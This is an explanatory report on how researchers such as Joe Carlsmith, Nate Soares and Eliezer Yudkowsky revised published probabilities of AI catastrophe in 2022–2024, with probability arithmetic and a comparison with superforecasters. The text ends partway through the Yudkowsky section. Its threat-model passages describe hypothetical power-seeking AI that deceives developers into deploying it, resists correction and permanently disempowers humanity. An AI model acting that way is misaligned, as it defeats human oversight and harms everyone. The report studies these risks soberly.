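# How concerned researchers revised their published probabilities of AI catastrophe, 2022–2024

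## What a published catastrophe probability says, and how it can change

A catastrophe probability is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The nickname "p(doom)" comes from the community around the online forum LessWrong, whose members like to attach percentages to uncertain beliefs, and it spread to newspapers in 2023. Because there are no past AI catastrophes to count, a figure such as 10% measures how strongly someone believes the claim after weighing the arguments, and two careful people with the same evidence can give very different probabilities.

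Most researchers who publish such figures are thinking mainly of an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not anyone dies. How likely a takeover seems to someone depends partly on their timelines, meaning their probabilities for when AI of a given power will exist. It also depends on their views about alignment difficulty, or how hard it is to build powerful AI systems that reliably do what their developers intend, and about the governance response, which covers whatever governments, companies and the public do to prevent or contain dangerous AI. Between 2022 and 2024, events gave people reason to rethink all three, sometimes within the same month, and many published new numbers. It is hard to tell which belief led to a particular new number.

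### What happened between November 2022 and November 2023

ChatGPT came first, on 30 November 2022. OpenAI (2022) had further trained a language model from its GPT-3.5 series with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People ranked candidate replies by quality. OpenAI trained a second model on those rankings, then trained the chatbot to give replies that the second model scored highly. According to an account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2023), some employees bet on how many users ChatGPT would have in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president announced a million users within five days.

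GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023. OpenAI reported in *GPT-4* that the model scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. It also reported that the new model was 82% less likely to answer requests for disallowed content, but conceded that users could still elicit bad behaviour from it. A reader worried about takeover could draw opposite lessons from the release, that powerful AI was closer and that a company had become better at steering it.

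The other dates concern how people responded. On 22 March 2023, the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to step in if the laboratories would not. By 5 May the institute had counted 27,565 signatures. On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks laid the ground for systems like ChatGPT, announced that he was leaving Google so that he could talk freely about the dangers of AI, according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). Hinton also signed a one-sentence statement of 30 May, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among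 the other signatories Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; no leader from Meta had signed.

Governments came last, with the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government (2023) announced that on the opening day 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union had agreed a declaration on the opportunities and risks of the most advanced AI. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes the declaration as recognising a shared consensus and the need for joint action on safety.

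ChatGPT's release and the extinction statement were exactly six months apart. If someone gave one figure in autumn 2022 and a different one in summer 2023, every event on this calendar except the Bletchley summit happened in between, so the dates of the two figures do little to identify what caused the change.

### One list, several questions

On 25 March 2023, eleven days after GPT-4's release and three days after the pause letter, the blogger Scott Alexander collected the catastrophe probabilities then in circulation (Astral Codex Ten, 2023).

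| Person or group | Who they are | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Aaronson | computer scientist, then working at OpenAI | 2% |
| William MacAskill | philosopher | 3% |
| Median machine learning researcher | respondents to a survey by Katja Grace | 5–10% |
| Paul Christiano | alignment researcher | 10–20% |
| Average person working in AI alignment | | about 30% |
| Scott Alexander | blogger | about 33% |
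| Eli Lifland | competitive forecaster | 35% |
| Holden Karnofsky | former head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy | 50%, on "a somewhat related question" |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | above 90% |

Alexander warned that the list wrongly makes it look as if everyone but Yudkowsky is at 50% or below, because he had trouble thinking of other well-known pessimists who had named a specific number. Some people also refuse to give a number. According to the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda declined to give an interviewer one because he had little confidence in any answer and believed that routinely asking for quick estimates makes them look more important than they are. The published record therefore over-represents people who are comfortable stating percentages, and there is no good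 reason to think their changes of mind match everyone else's.

The bigger difficulty is that the people on the list did not all answer the same question. Aaronson's 2% began as a misunderstanding. In an earlier blog post, Aaronson had named 0.02 as a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of existential catastrophe that might be acceptable in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Some readers took it for a forecast, and the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz asked why it was so low. Aaronson replied in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that the probability "crucially depends on how you phrase the question". Aaronson had assigned far more than 2% to an existential catastrophe of any origin in the coming century even before AI became a factor, and expected AI to have some causal part in such a catastrophe simply because it would have a part in everything. But Aaronson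 gave a probability of only around 2% that the generative AI race would play a *central* causal role in human extinction.

In October 2026 Aaronson gave a range of 5 to 50%, depending on the definition of doom, and counted scenarios in which humans doom themselves and AI has a causal role. This may not be a rise from 2%, even though the numbers are higher, because in 2023 Aaronson already placed the broader event far above 2%.

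MacAskill and Lifland, on the other hand, do disagree, because their estimates cover the same outcome over the same period. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) puts the probability of misaligned AI takeover this century at around 3% and attributes most of the risk humanity faces to hot or cold wars between great powers. In *My take on What We Owe the Future*, Lifland gave 35%, little of which depended on a great-power war, and was 90% confident that 3% was too low.

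### How two numbers can differ without disagreement

The most common source of confusion is which outcome the probability refers to. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential risk to include both the annihilation of Earth-originating intelligent life and anything that permanently and drastically curtails its potential. Suppose that AI systems take almost all of the reachable universe and leave humans the solar system, where they live safely and well. This can count as an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, because humanity has lost nearly everything it could have had, but many people would not call it doom. In the debate under *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)*, another LessWrong post, one participant pointed out that a 20% probability of doom is compatible with a 90–98% probability of existential catastrophe. Another wanted to reserve the term "existential catastrophe"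 for losses above 99.999% of humanity's potential, because a future with the remaining 1% could still be extraordinarily good. Philosophers have not settled on a definition either. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves considers four broad approaches, beginning with human extinction, and concedes that arguments for one over another are often far from conclusive.

People who make the same forecast can give different probabilities of doom because they define doom differently. A commenter on Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) imagined Alice, whose figure is 90%, and Bob, whose figure is 5%. Both expect that AI will very probably take power from humans permanently, but Alice counts that as doom, while Bob counts only the killing of everyone. The discussion of *Taboo P(doom)* raises the opposite worry, that two people may give the same number when one means extinction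 and the other a loss of power, dangers that plausibly call for different remedies.

The deadline for a probability matters just as much. King contrasts the probability that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years with the probability that it does so within 80 to 200 years. A reader of *Stop talking about p(doom)* on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, described how someone could coherently give a high figure for 2100 and a low one for 2030. That person would think that current language models will never become artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) but that AGI, once built, will be hard to align.

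A conditional estimate is the probability of one event if another happens, such as catastrophe if someone builds human-level AI. A forecaster who sees a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2070, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it arrives, can honestly answer "20%" or "10%", and a journalist may print either. Yudkowsky dislikes p(doom) figures partly for this reason. In the thread that *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces, he asks for probabilities conditional on what people do, notes that people with the same number "may have wildly different models", and would rather ask which minimum policy would be enough to prevent extinction. The post proposes giving one figure for catastrophe if people build superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques, and another for catastrophe overall. That would separate how hard the problem is from how competently people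 handle it. A commenter objected that developers will be using other techniques by then, so the conditional figure could greatly exaggerate the danger. The objection is fair, but it applies only if readers mistake the conditional figure for a forecast, and publishing both figures helps them avoid that.

Finally, a published probability may be an independent impression, based only on the researcher's own reasoning, or an all-things-considered estimate, which also takes other people's views into account. The EA Forum's *Independent impression* traces the distinction through several authors, including Gregory Lewis, who wrote of "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered". The distinction matters for tracking revisions because an all-things-considered estimate can rise when respected colleagues become more worried, even without new evidence about AI. If several people in one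 community publish such estimates, readers may count the same change of mind several times.

### Splitting the total into three factors

The headline total is the single overall percentage, before anyone splits it into parts. For a takeover by misaligned AI there is a simple split:

P(catastrophe by the deadline) = P(arrival) × P(misalignment, given arrival) × P(containment failure, given arrival and misalignment)

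Arrival means that powerful AI exists by the deadline. Misalignment means that this AI does not reliably do what its developers intend, and containment failure means that institutions do not stop it in time. The probabilities can be multiplied only because each one assumes that the earlier events have happened. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a finer split, with six premises. The three-part split leaves out catastrophes in which AI obeys its owners, for instance in a great-power war, so it fits Lifland's 35% better than Aaronson's broader figures.

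Suppose that in the summer of 2022 a researcher gives probabilities of 0.5 for arrival, 0.5 for misalignment and 0.4 for containment failure, which multiply to 10%. By the end of 2023, after seeing ChatGPT and GPT-4, the researcher expects powerful AI sooner and raises arrival to 0.8. Misalignment drops to 0.4 because the behavior of RLHF-trained assistants makes alignment look a little easier. Containment failure drops to 0.3 because the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit make governments look more alert to the risk. The new total is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 9.6%.

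| Case | Arrival | Misalignment | Containment failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 10% |
| All three views change | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 9.6% |
| Doubling through arrival | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 20% |
| Doubling through misalignment | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 20% |
| Doubling through containment failure | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Doubling through a little of each | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.50 | about 20% |

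This researcher has changed every view, but the total has hardly moved because the changes nearly cancel when multiplied: 1.6 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.96. Someone who saw only the two totals would wrongly conclude that a year of startling news had not changed the researcher's views.

A rise is just as hard to interpret. The total can double from 10% to 20% through an increase in any one factor, or through increases of at most 13 percentage points in all three. The factors can't be calculated from the published total alone, but arithmetic can sometimes rule out an explanation. If someone's total is 10% and they already give powerful AI a 0.7 probability of arriving in time, becoming certain that it will would raise their total only to about 14%. If their total doubles and the only reason they give is shorter timelines, some other belief must have changed too.

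### Dependence and deadlines

That calculation holds the other factors fixed, but in practice they tend to move together, because earlier arrival leaves less time to solve alignment and less time for governments to act. If the probability of arrival rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and nothing else changes, the total goes from 10% to 16%. If the researcher also thinks that hurried developers make more mistakes and that slow legislatures will be caught unprepared, the probability of misalignment might rise to 0.6 and that of containment failure to 0.5, which brings the total to 24%. The shorter timeline causes the whole 14-point increase, but 8 of those points come through its effect on beliefs about alignment and governance. Aaronson encountered this reasoning on a trip to the Bay Area in early 2023, when friends asked whether OpenAI had drawn Google into a race that would use up the little time left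 for alignment.

Shorter timelines could instead lower some of the other factors. A person who thinks that the training methods of 2023 yield fairly benign systems could lower the misalignment factor as timelines shorten, because advanced AI would be more likely to arrive while developers still use those methods. Public alarm could also bring regulation forward. So "my timelines got shorter" doesn't fully explain a new total unless the speaker says how shorter timelines affect the rest of the estimate.

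A change in timelines has less effect on an estimate with no deadline. Suppose two people agree on everything, with misalignment at 0.5 and containment failure at 0.4, but one reports the probability of catastrophe by 2050 and the other the probability of catastrophe at any time. Both then come to expect powerful AI about twenty years earlier than before. For the first person, the probability that it arrives by 2050 rises from, say, 0.4 to 0.8, and the total doubles from 8% to 16%. The second person's probability that it arrives eventually was already 0.95 and doesn't change, so the total stays at 19% despite the same change of mind. A distant deadline has almost the same effect as no deadline. If someone expected powerful AI by 2060 and now expects it by 2035, the probability of arrival before 2100 barely changes, which makes "this century" figures such as MacAskill's and Lifland's rather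 insensitive to timelines. In an estimate conditional on AGI, the probability of arrival is 1 by definition.

If a researcher's estimate has no deadline, or is conditional on AGI, shorter timelines can therefore raise it only by leaving less time for alignment and governance. A researcher who thinks the extra years would have been wasted has no such reason to raise the estimate.

### What counts as a revision

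A published probability can change without a change of mind, so this report distinguishes three cases. A documented revision consists of two dated public figures from one person on the same question, with the same outcome, deadline and conditions, where both are independent impressions or both are all-things-considered estimates. A reported direction is a person's statement that their estimate went up or down, without two comparable figures to show by how much. In the third case, the figures differ but so does the wording, which means the person has answered a different question and the pair is not evidence of a change in belief. Aaronson's 2% in 2023 and 5–50% in 2026 are an example, as are many of the pairs a reader could assemble from Christiano's figures, which concern different outcomes.

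Even a documented revision is weak evidence of a real change of view if it is small. Alexander, after settling on about 33%, admitted to going "back and forth more than I can really justify". If someone's estimate varies by ten points from week to week, two interviews can record different numbers without any lasting change of view. A range can also hide movement, since a researcher who said 10–20% in both 2022 and 2024 may have moved from the bottom of the range to the top.

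Revisions should also follow conservation of expected evidence, the rule that today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities one expects to hold later, each weighted by how likely it is. Someone at 10% may think there is a one-in-three chance that the next few years of AI will push them to 20%. Their probability in the other two-thirds of cases must then average 5%, since a third of 20 plus two-thirds of 5 is 10. A person who is confident of being more worried next year should be more worried now. By the same rule, someone who in 2021 fully expected a system like ChatGPT by the end of 2022 had no reason to revise their probability when it appeared, while someone who had thought it decades away had good reason to. How far a person moved thus depends on what they had expected as well as on what happened, and most people did not write their expectations down beforehand.

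## Joe Carlsmith: from 5% to above 10% before ChatGPT

In April 2021, Joe Carlsmith, then working at Open Philanthropy, estimated about a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the public alarm of 2023 came too late to have caused the change. Carlsmith had published a probability for each premise behind his first estimate, and in 2023 he wrote an essay about why he had come to think that estimate too low, so outsiders can check his explanation against his numbers.

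### Six premises and their product

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers only AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. And they model the world well enough to predict how gaining power over people would affect their chances of achieving those objectives. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

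Power helps with almost any objective, so a capable planner with the wrong objective has a reason to seek it. Carlsmith explained the worry in plainer terms in a March 2022 talk, two months before the revision, which he published as *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*. An APS system with a bad objective would work against the people trying to stop it, whereas nuclear fallout is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. He has in mind a system that is good at pursuing the wrong thing, like an employee who cleverly steals the company's money rather than one who gives a bad presentation.

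The argument has six premises, all with a deadline of 2070, and Carlsmith gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones hold. The last column below shows what the overall probability would be if he became certain of the premise in that row and changed nothing else.

| Premise | Probability | Running product | Total if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
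| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
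| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

Premises 1 and 2 roughly cover arrival in the three-factor split, premise 3 covers misalignment, and premises 4 and 5 cover containment.

Carlsmith's reasons for doubt show where his estimate could change. On premise 2, he thought that collections of specialised systems might do the work without any of them being an agent. On premise 3, he expected a perfectly aligned system to be very hard to build, but the premise uses a lower standard, under which a system only has to avoid seeking power in the situations it actually meets. He thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot with that. He also wasn't sure how often a system would deceive its developers into deploying it, since that requires a particular pattern of incentives and developers would be watching for it.

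On premise 4 he expected smaller accidents to come first and give people time to react, though he was pessimistic about international coordination. On premise 5 he noted that a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of disempowering everyone.

Carlsmith presented the 5% as a rough estimate. He would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. His later figure of above 10% is outside that 1–10% range, which is some reason to think his view really changed.

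### Which premise moved

In the May 2022 note, Carlsmith wrote that his estimate had gone up since April 2021 and now stood above 10%. He did not say which premise had changed. Becoming certain that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 would raise the total only to 7.9%, so shorter timelines alone cannot explain the increase. Certainty about both premises 1 and 2 would give 9.9%, and nobody had grounds for certainty in 2022. Only premise 3 or premise 5 could have raised the total past 10% alone, and either would have had to go from 40% to about 78%. Raising each of the first five premises by between 6 and 11 points would also bring the total to 10%.

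The 5% counts only catastrophes in which all six premises hold, while one version of the 2022 note refers to existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI in general. Carlsmith estimates that the broader definition adds a percentage point or two, which could explain part of the rise but not most of it.

Carlsmith explained the change in his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*. In 2021 he had put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and the chance that the systems would exist at 65%, which implied a risk of about 8% if they did exist. This committed him to thinking, if he ever saw machines that surpass humans in science, strategy and persuasion, that humanity had a 92% chance of coming through. Soon after publishing those estimates, he realised that he expected to be very scared in that situation, and that 8% was too low to match.

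Carlsmith attributes the mistake to how distant the danger felt. A young man leaving for a war may say that the trenches will be terrible and that some of his friends will die, but not take it in until he is there. Carlsmith had similarly accepted the arguments about AI for years without being able to picture the outcome. He remembers asking someone late one night at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute how to imagine AI killing everyone, and being told "whirling knives". The probabilities he set did not reflect how he would react to a real superintelligent machine.

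Carlsmith grants that later fear is not always evidence. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem much more likely once the plane is in the air, and should not raise their estimate beforehand to match. He calls it a judgment call when to count such fear as evidence. On AI, he trusts his future self over his present one because that self will have seen more. By the same rule, if he meets advanced AI and finds it less frightening than he expected, he should conclude that he was too worried before.

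On this account, Carlsmith raised his estimate because he changed his view of what happens once the systems exist, and their arrival date had little to do with it. The arithmetic is consistent with this. But the explanation doesn't show whether he came to think an 8% conditional risk was too low because alignment is harder than he had allowed or because institutions would respond worse. He also wrote the essay a year after the revision, when GPT-4 was out and, he says, the previous six months had made his gut more worried, which may have coloured his memory of 2022.

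Carlsmith reckons that in 2021 he should have given less than even odds to later more than doubling his estimate. Perhaps he then received evidence strong enough to justify the increase. Or perhaps, he writes, "I was just wrong", and the best response is to say "oops" and try to do better.

### How much extra worry a person can foresee

The limit of less than even odds follows from conservation of expected evidence, which requires the average of your possible future beliefs to equal your current belief. Carlsmith shows that you can still predict which direction your beliefs will probably move, though people often take the rule to forbid this. If you are 99% sure that a candidate has won an election and are about to open the newspaper, you should be 99% sure that your confidence will rise to 100%. The 1% chance that it will fall to zero balances the likely small rise.

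His main example uses a future model, GPT-6. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart". If it is, your probability of catastrophe will be 50%, and if it isn't, 10%. Your probability today should be

80% × 50% + 20% × 10% = 42%.

Someone who puts the probability at 42% can coherently expect to become more worried, for example if they see an 80% chance that their estimate will rise to 50%. They could not coherently say 10% now while expecting that, because an 80% chance of later being at 50% implies a current probability of at least 40%.

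Carlsmith shows how even someone who calculates their probability of doom from their expected future views can end up with inconsistent estimates. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be scary smart. You guess that your probability of doom would then be 20%, and 10% otherwise, so your estimate now is 80% × 20% + 20% × 10% = 18%. But when a scary-smart GPT-6 arrives, you feel alarmed and your estimate jumps to 50%. This inconsistency will lead you to accept losing bets. If you own a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom, and someone asks you to promise to sell it for $30 if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, you will agree, because you expect to value it at $20 in that case. When the day comes, you value it at $50 but have to sell it for $30.

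By the same rule, people can expect at most a 1 in x chance that their probability will ever grow x-fold. If someone at 5% has a chance q of later reaching 10%, the average of their later beliefs is at least q × 10%, because probabilities can't go below zero. That average has to equal 5%, so q can be at most one half. The chance of a tenfold rise is at most 10%.

The cap is severe for people with tiny probabilities. Carlsmith's example is the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the probability of this kind of catastrophe at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Someone with that estimate should allow at most a 0.01% chance of ever seeing evidence that raises it to 0.2%. If seeing an impressive GPT-6 would raise it to 1%, they must have given such a model less than a one-in-50,000 chance. Someone who expected that model because of the trend in AI progress could not consistently hold the 0.00002%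 estimate and also think that seeing the model would raise it to 1%. The cap also applies to pessimists. Someone who puts doom at 99.99% should give less than a 1% chance to ever falling to 99%.

Carlsmith's doubling is not damning by this standard, because a coherent forecaster at 5% could have put the chance of such a rise as high as 50%. He is troubled instead that he did not ask himself in 2021 whether he secretly expected to get more worried. Someone who thinks a claim is probably false should usually expect the evidence to lower their probability over time. His 5% roughly implied that the arguments for disaster would probably come to look confused.

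But there are exceptions, and one applies well to AI. Carlsmith borrows it from Katja Grace, the researcher who ran the survey in Alexander's list. In her example, you are in a boat and 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign one mile ahead will say so. If there is one, you think there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill you. Your probability of dying is now 8%, but there is an 80% chance that you will pass no sign and your estimate will rise to 10%, even though you will probably survive.

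The boat example can fit a person who thinks AGI is likely this century but probably survivable, provided that evidence about how dangerous it is arrives late. It no longer fits if developers can learn early on whether their systems seek power. Even where it fits, it allows only a small rise. In 2021, Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that APS systems would arrive and an 8% chance of catastrophe if they did. On those figures, the foreseeable rise is from 5% to 8%, and he would reach 8% only when he was sure that APS systems were coming. His estimate had passed 10% by May 2022.

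Carlsmith warns against relying too heavily on this mathematics. He imagines someone who is asked for the probability that the next president will be a potato, says one in 10^50, and a moment later prefers one in 10^40. The second answer is ten billion times the first, but the person has learned nothing in between and had no well-formed belief to begin with. Carlsmith also reports Grace's suggestion that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, so they give different numbers on different days, much as Paul Christiano has said of himself. If so, a rule about ideal reasoners constrains the average of many days' answers better than any single answer.

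### What one path of beliefs can prove

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019), the economists Augenblick and Rabin turned the same rule into a statistical test of whether someone is changing their mind rationally. The test doesn't require knowing what evidence the person has seen. It compares movement, which is the sum of the squared changes in a probability, with uncertainty reduction. Uncertainty is p × (1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%, and uncertainty reduction is its value at the start minus its value at the end. For a rational reasoner whose starting belief was sound, expected movement equals expected uncertainty reduction, whatever the source of the evidence.

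In their coin example, you will see two fair coin tosses and want to know whether both come up heads. You start at 25%, with an uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Half the time the first toss is tails and you drop to 0%, a movement of 0.25² = 0.0625. Otherwise you rise to 50% and then go to 0% or 100%, a movement of 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125. The average movement is 0.1875, the same as your initial uncertainty.

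If a belief goes from p to q, movement minus uncertainty reduction simplifies to (2p − 1)(p − q). By conservation of expected evidence, q equals p on average, so the expected difference is zero. When the difference is positive over many changes of belief, the person tends to drift back towards 50%, so they keep changing their mind without becoming more certain.

Going from 5% to 10% is a movement of 0.05² = 0.0025. Uncertainty rises from 0.0475 to 0.09, a reduction of −0.0425, so movement exceeds uncertainty reduction by 0.045. Irrational drift would also produce a positive difference, but even for a coherent person the two quantities are equal only on average. A coherent person at 5% might have been equally likely to go to 10% or drop to zero, and the drop would have produced a difference of −0.045, cancelling the other. We see only the revision Carlsmith made, so the excess alone does not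 show that he updated irrationally.

A single path of beliefs can fail the test only if it moves a great deal. Augenblick and Rabin show that, for someone who starts at 5%, total movement of 0.95 or more should occur at most one time in twenty. Carlsmith's published step comes to 0.0025, so he would need 380 steps of that size before the test cast serious doubt on his updating. Their main test, which pools many changes of belief, requires total movement of at least 3. Their formulas also need every intermediate belief, but Carlsmith published only two figures, one of them a lower bound. The mood swings between 1% and 10% that he mentions would add movement, but nobody recorded them.

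The test is more informative when applied to pooled data. In a dataset of more than three thousand forecasters who gave probabilities on nearly 300 geopolitical events, Augenblick and Rabin found about 20% more movement than uncertainty reduction. So people who forecast regularly change their minds somewhat too much, on average. The test can't show whether Carlsmith did so in 2022.

### Does multiplying premises make the answer too low?

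Carlsmith's first critics blamed his method for the low figure. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who put his own total at 77% or more, calls the problem the multi-stage fallacy in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021). If someone splits a claim into n steps and tries to sound reasonably uncertain by staying near 50% on each, the product will be near 1 in 2^n, however strong the case is. Six steps give about 1.5% and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between those figures, and Soares suspected that the format had largely produced it.

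Soares's remedy is to let the early premises change your mind about the later ones. If the first few steps of a story surprise you by coming true, the story probably has something right about it, and the remaining steps deserve much higher probabilities. He also wanted to see survival written as a chain of conditions. Suppose humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, an alignment problem that turns out fairly easy, and a competent research culture. If someone gives these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. He offered the numbers only to illustrate how the answer can depend on which outcome is written as a chain.

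Carlsmith replied that some claims really do depend on several things all happening. Splitting a claim into parts is the right way to see how unlikely it is that, for example, you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. He thought the core argument about AI has at least two or three such steps, since someone has to build the systems, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it. Almost any story of AI takeover also involves his last three premises. He agreed that correlations between premises matter, and proposed to make them explicit by adding the common cause as a separate premise. He also doubted that humanity needs all three things on Soares's list to survive.

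Soares's numbers suggest that the format explains only part of the gap. He got 77% on a three-premise version of the argument and 69% on the six-premise version, a drop of about 8 points, but he and Carlsmith were more than 60 points apart. The effect could be larger for Carlsmith, whose probabilities were nearer the middle. Carlsmith's three-premise version, 65% × 35% × 20%, also gives about 5%, but it is not an independent check because he had grown used to the six premises and adjusted his figures to be consistent.

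The exchange may help explain the revision. Soares argued that few AI systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage yet too weak to disempower humanity. Carlsmith answered in 2021, before the note, that he had been thinking about revising premise 5 to reflect a stronger link between the two. Premise 5 is one of two premises that could have doubled his total alone, but he did not publish a new value for it, so the exchange is only suggestive. Carlsmith's report also listed, among the dangers of multiplying probabilities, that people may fail to imagine properly what it would be like for the earlier premises to be true. That is very close to the mistake he diagnosed in 2023.

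Eli Lifland, the forecaster Alexander listed at 35%, made a related complaint in his review of the report. Carlsmith's premises concern how a particular set of systems might disempower humanity. Lifland thought it more natural to ask how the world reaches a stable state in which none of its many companies and governments deploys such a system. Framed that way, avoiding disaster looks much harder, and very high probabilities on some premises no longer seem overconfident. Carlsmith agreed that such a state matters but thought that judging the overall odds of a good future would bring in misuse, other risks and much else outside his subject.

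Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, got a lower estimate from the same premises. In the Alignment Newsletter (2021), Shah reports filling in the probabilities without looking at Carlsmith's and getting 3%, then deciding that the figure for premise 4 had been too low and that the answer should be nearer 4%. Shah's revision, unlike Carlsmith's, is tied to a specific premise. Shah differed from Carlsmith mainly in being more optimistic about possible remedies, but considered the gap tiny compared with the uncertainty. Soares would predict this result from a careful person using this format, but it is also what one would expect if the risk really is a few per cent, so it can't settle the dispute.

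### The superforecasters and the later record

Open Philanthropy later paid the company Good Judgment to have superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, estimate the probabilities of the premises. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares their medians from May 2023 with Carlsmith's own figures. The comparison below adds Lifland's and Soares's numbers.

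| | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment hard | 4. Major damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | 69% |
| Superforecasters, 2023 | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

Lifland gave the same timelines as Carlsmith but an overall probability of catastrophe six times as high. The superforecasters expected the systems sooner than Carlsmith did and thought alignment would be harder. Those views alone would suggest a higher probability than his, but theirs was a fifth of his because they doubted that misaligned systems would do great damage or escape correction.

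Multiplying the forecasters' median probabilities for the premises gives about 0.2%, lower than the 1% they gave directly. Soares predicted a difference in this direction, though the product of a group's medians need not equal the median of its members' individual products. On a separate question, the forecasters gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070.

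By October 2023 Carlsmith had moved "somewhat" towards the superforecasters. Their written arguments had not changed his mind much, he was unsure how far their record on short-term questions carries over to 2070, and he had already allowed for thoughtful people being less worried than he was. He discounted their 40% on premise 6 in particular because whether human disempowerment is a catastrophe is largely a question of ethics. But he followed the rule from his essay and became a little less confident in his view when their numbers were low, because high numbers would have made him more confident.

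Carlsmith reports that his all-things-considered estimate fell, but he gives no figure. This is a different quantity from the one that rose in 2022. He writes that the superforecasters, together with financial markets and academic economists who do not expect explosive growth from AI, made him more sceptical of his "inside-view take", his independent impression. The arguments themselves had hardly moved him, but he put less weight on his own reading of them.

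## Eliezer Yudkowsky: near-certainty held through GPT-4

Carlsmith doubled his estimate before ChatGPT existed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was nearly certain of catastrophe before ChatGPT and stayed nearly certain after GPT-4. His MIRI colleague Nate Soares, who had told Carlsmith that 5% was far too low, also stayed nearly certain. By then chatbots followed instructions and gave sensible answers to moral questions, which many people took as good news about alignment. Matthew Barnett, a researcher at the AI forecasting group Epoch, argued in detail that Yudkowsky and Soares should have changed their minds. Both replied publicly, explaining their reasons and making concessions.

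### What they said before and after ChatGPT

Yudkowsky rarely gives a number. In "Death with Dignity", posted on LessWrong on 1 April 2022, he called it obvious that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". Some readers hoped it was an April Fools' joke. His MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger later explained, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's approval, that the only jokes were the title and one answer at the end.

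Jeffrey Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* summarised the post as claiming that humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a strategy that could plausibly work, and that the right response is to maximise the log odds of survival. Odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and log odds rise by the same amount each time the odds double. Going from 1 chance in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 is therefore about as much progress as going from 20% to 33%. The scale is most useful to someone who thinks survival is so unlikely that an improvement would hardly change the percentage.

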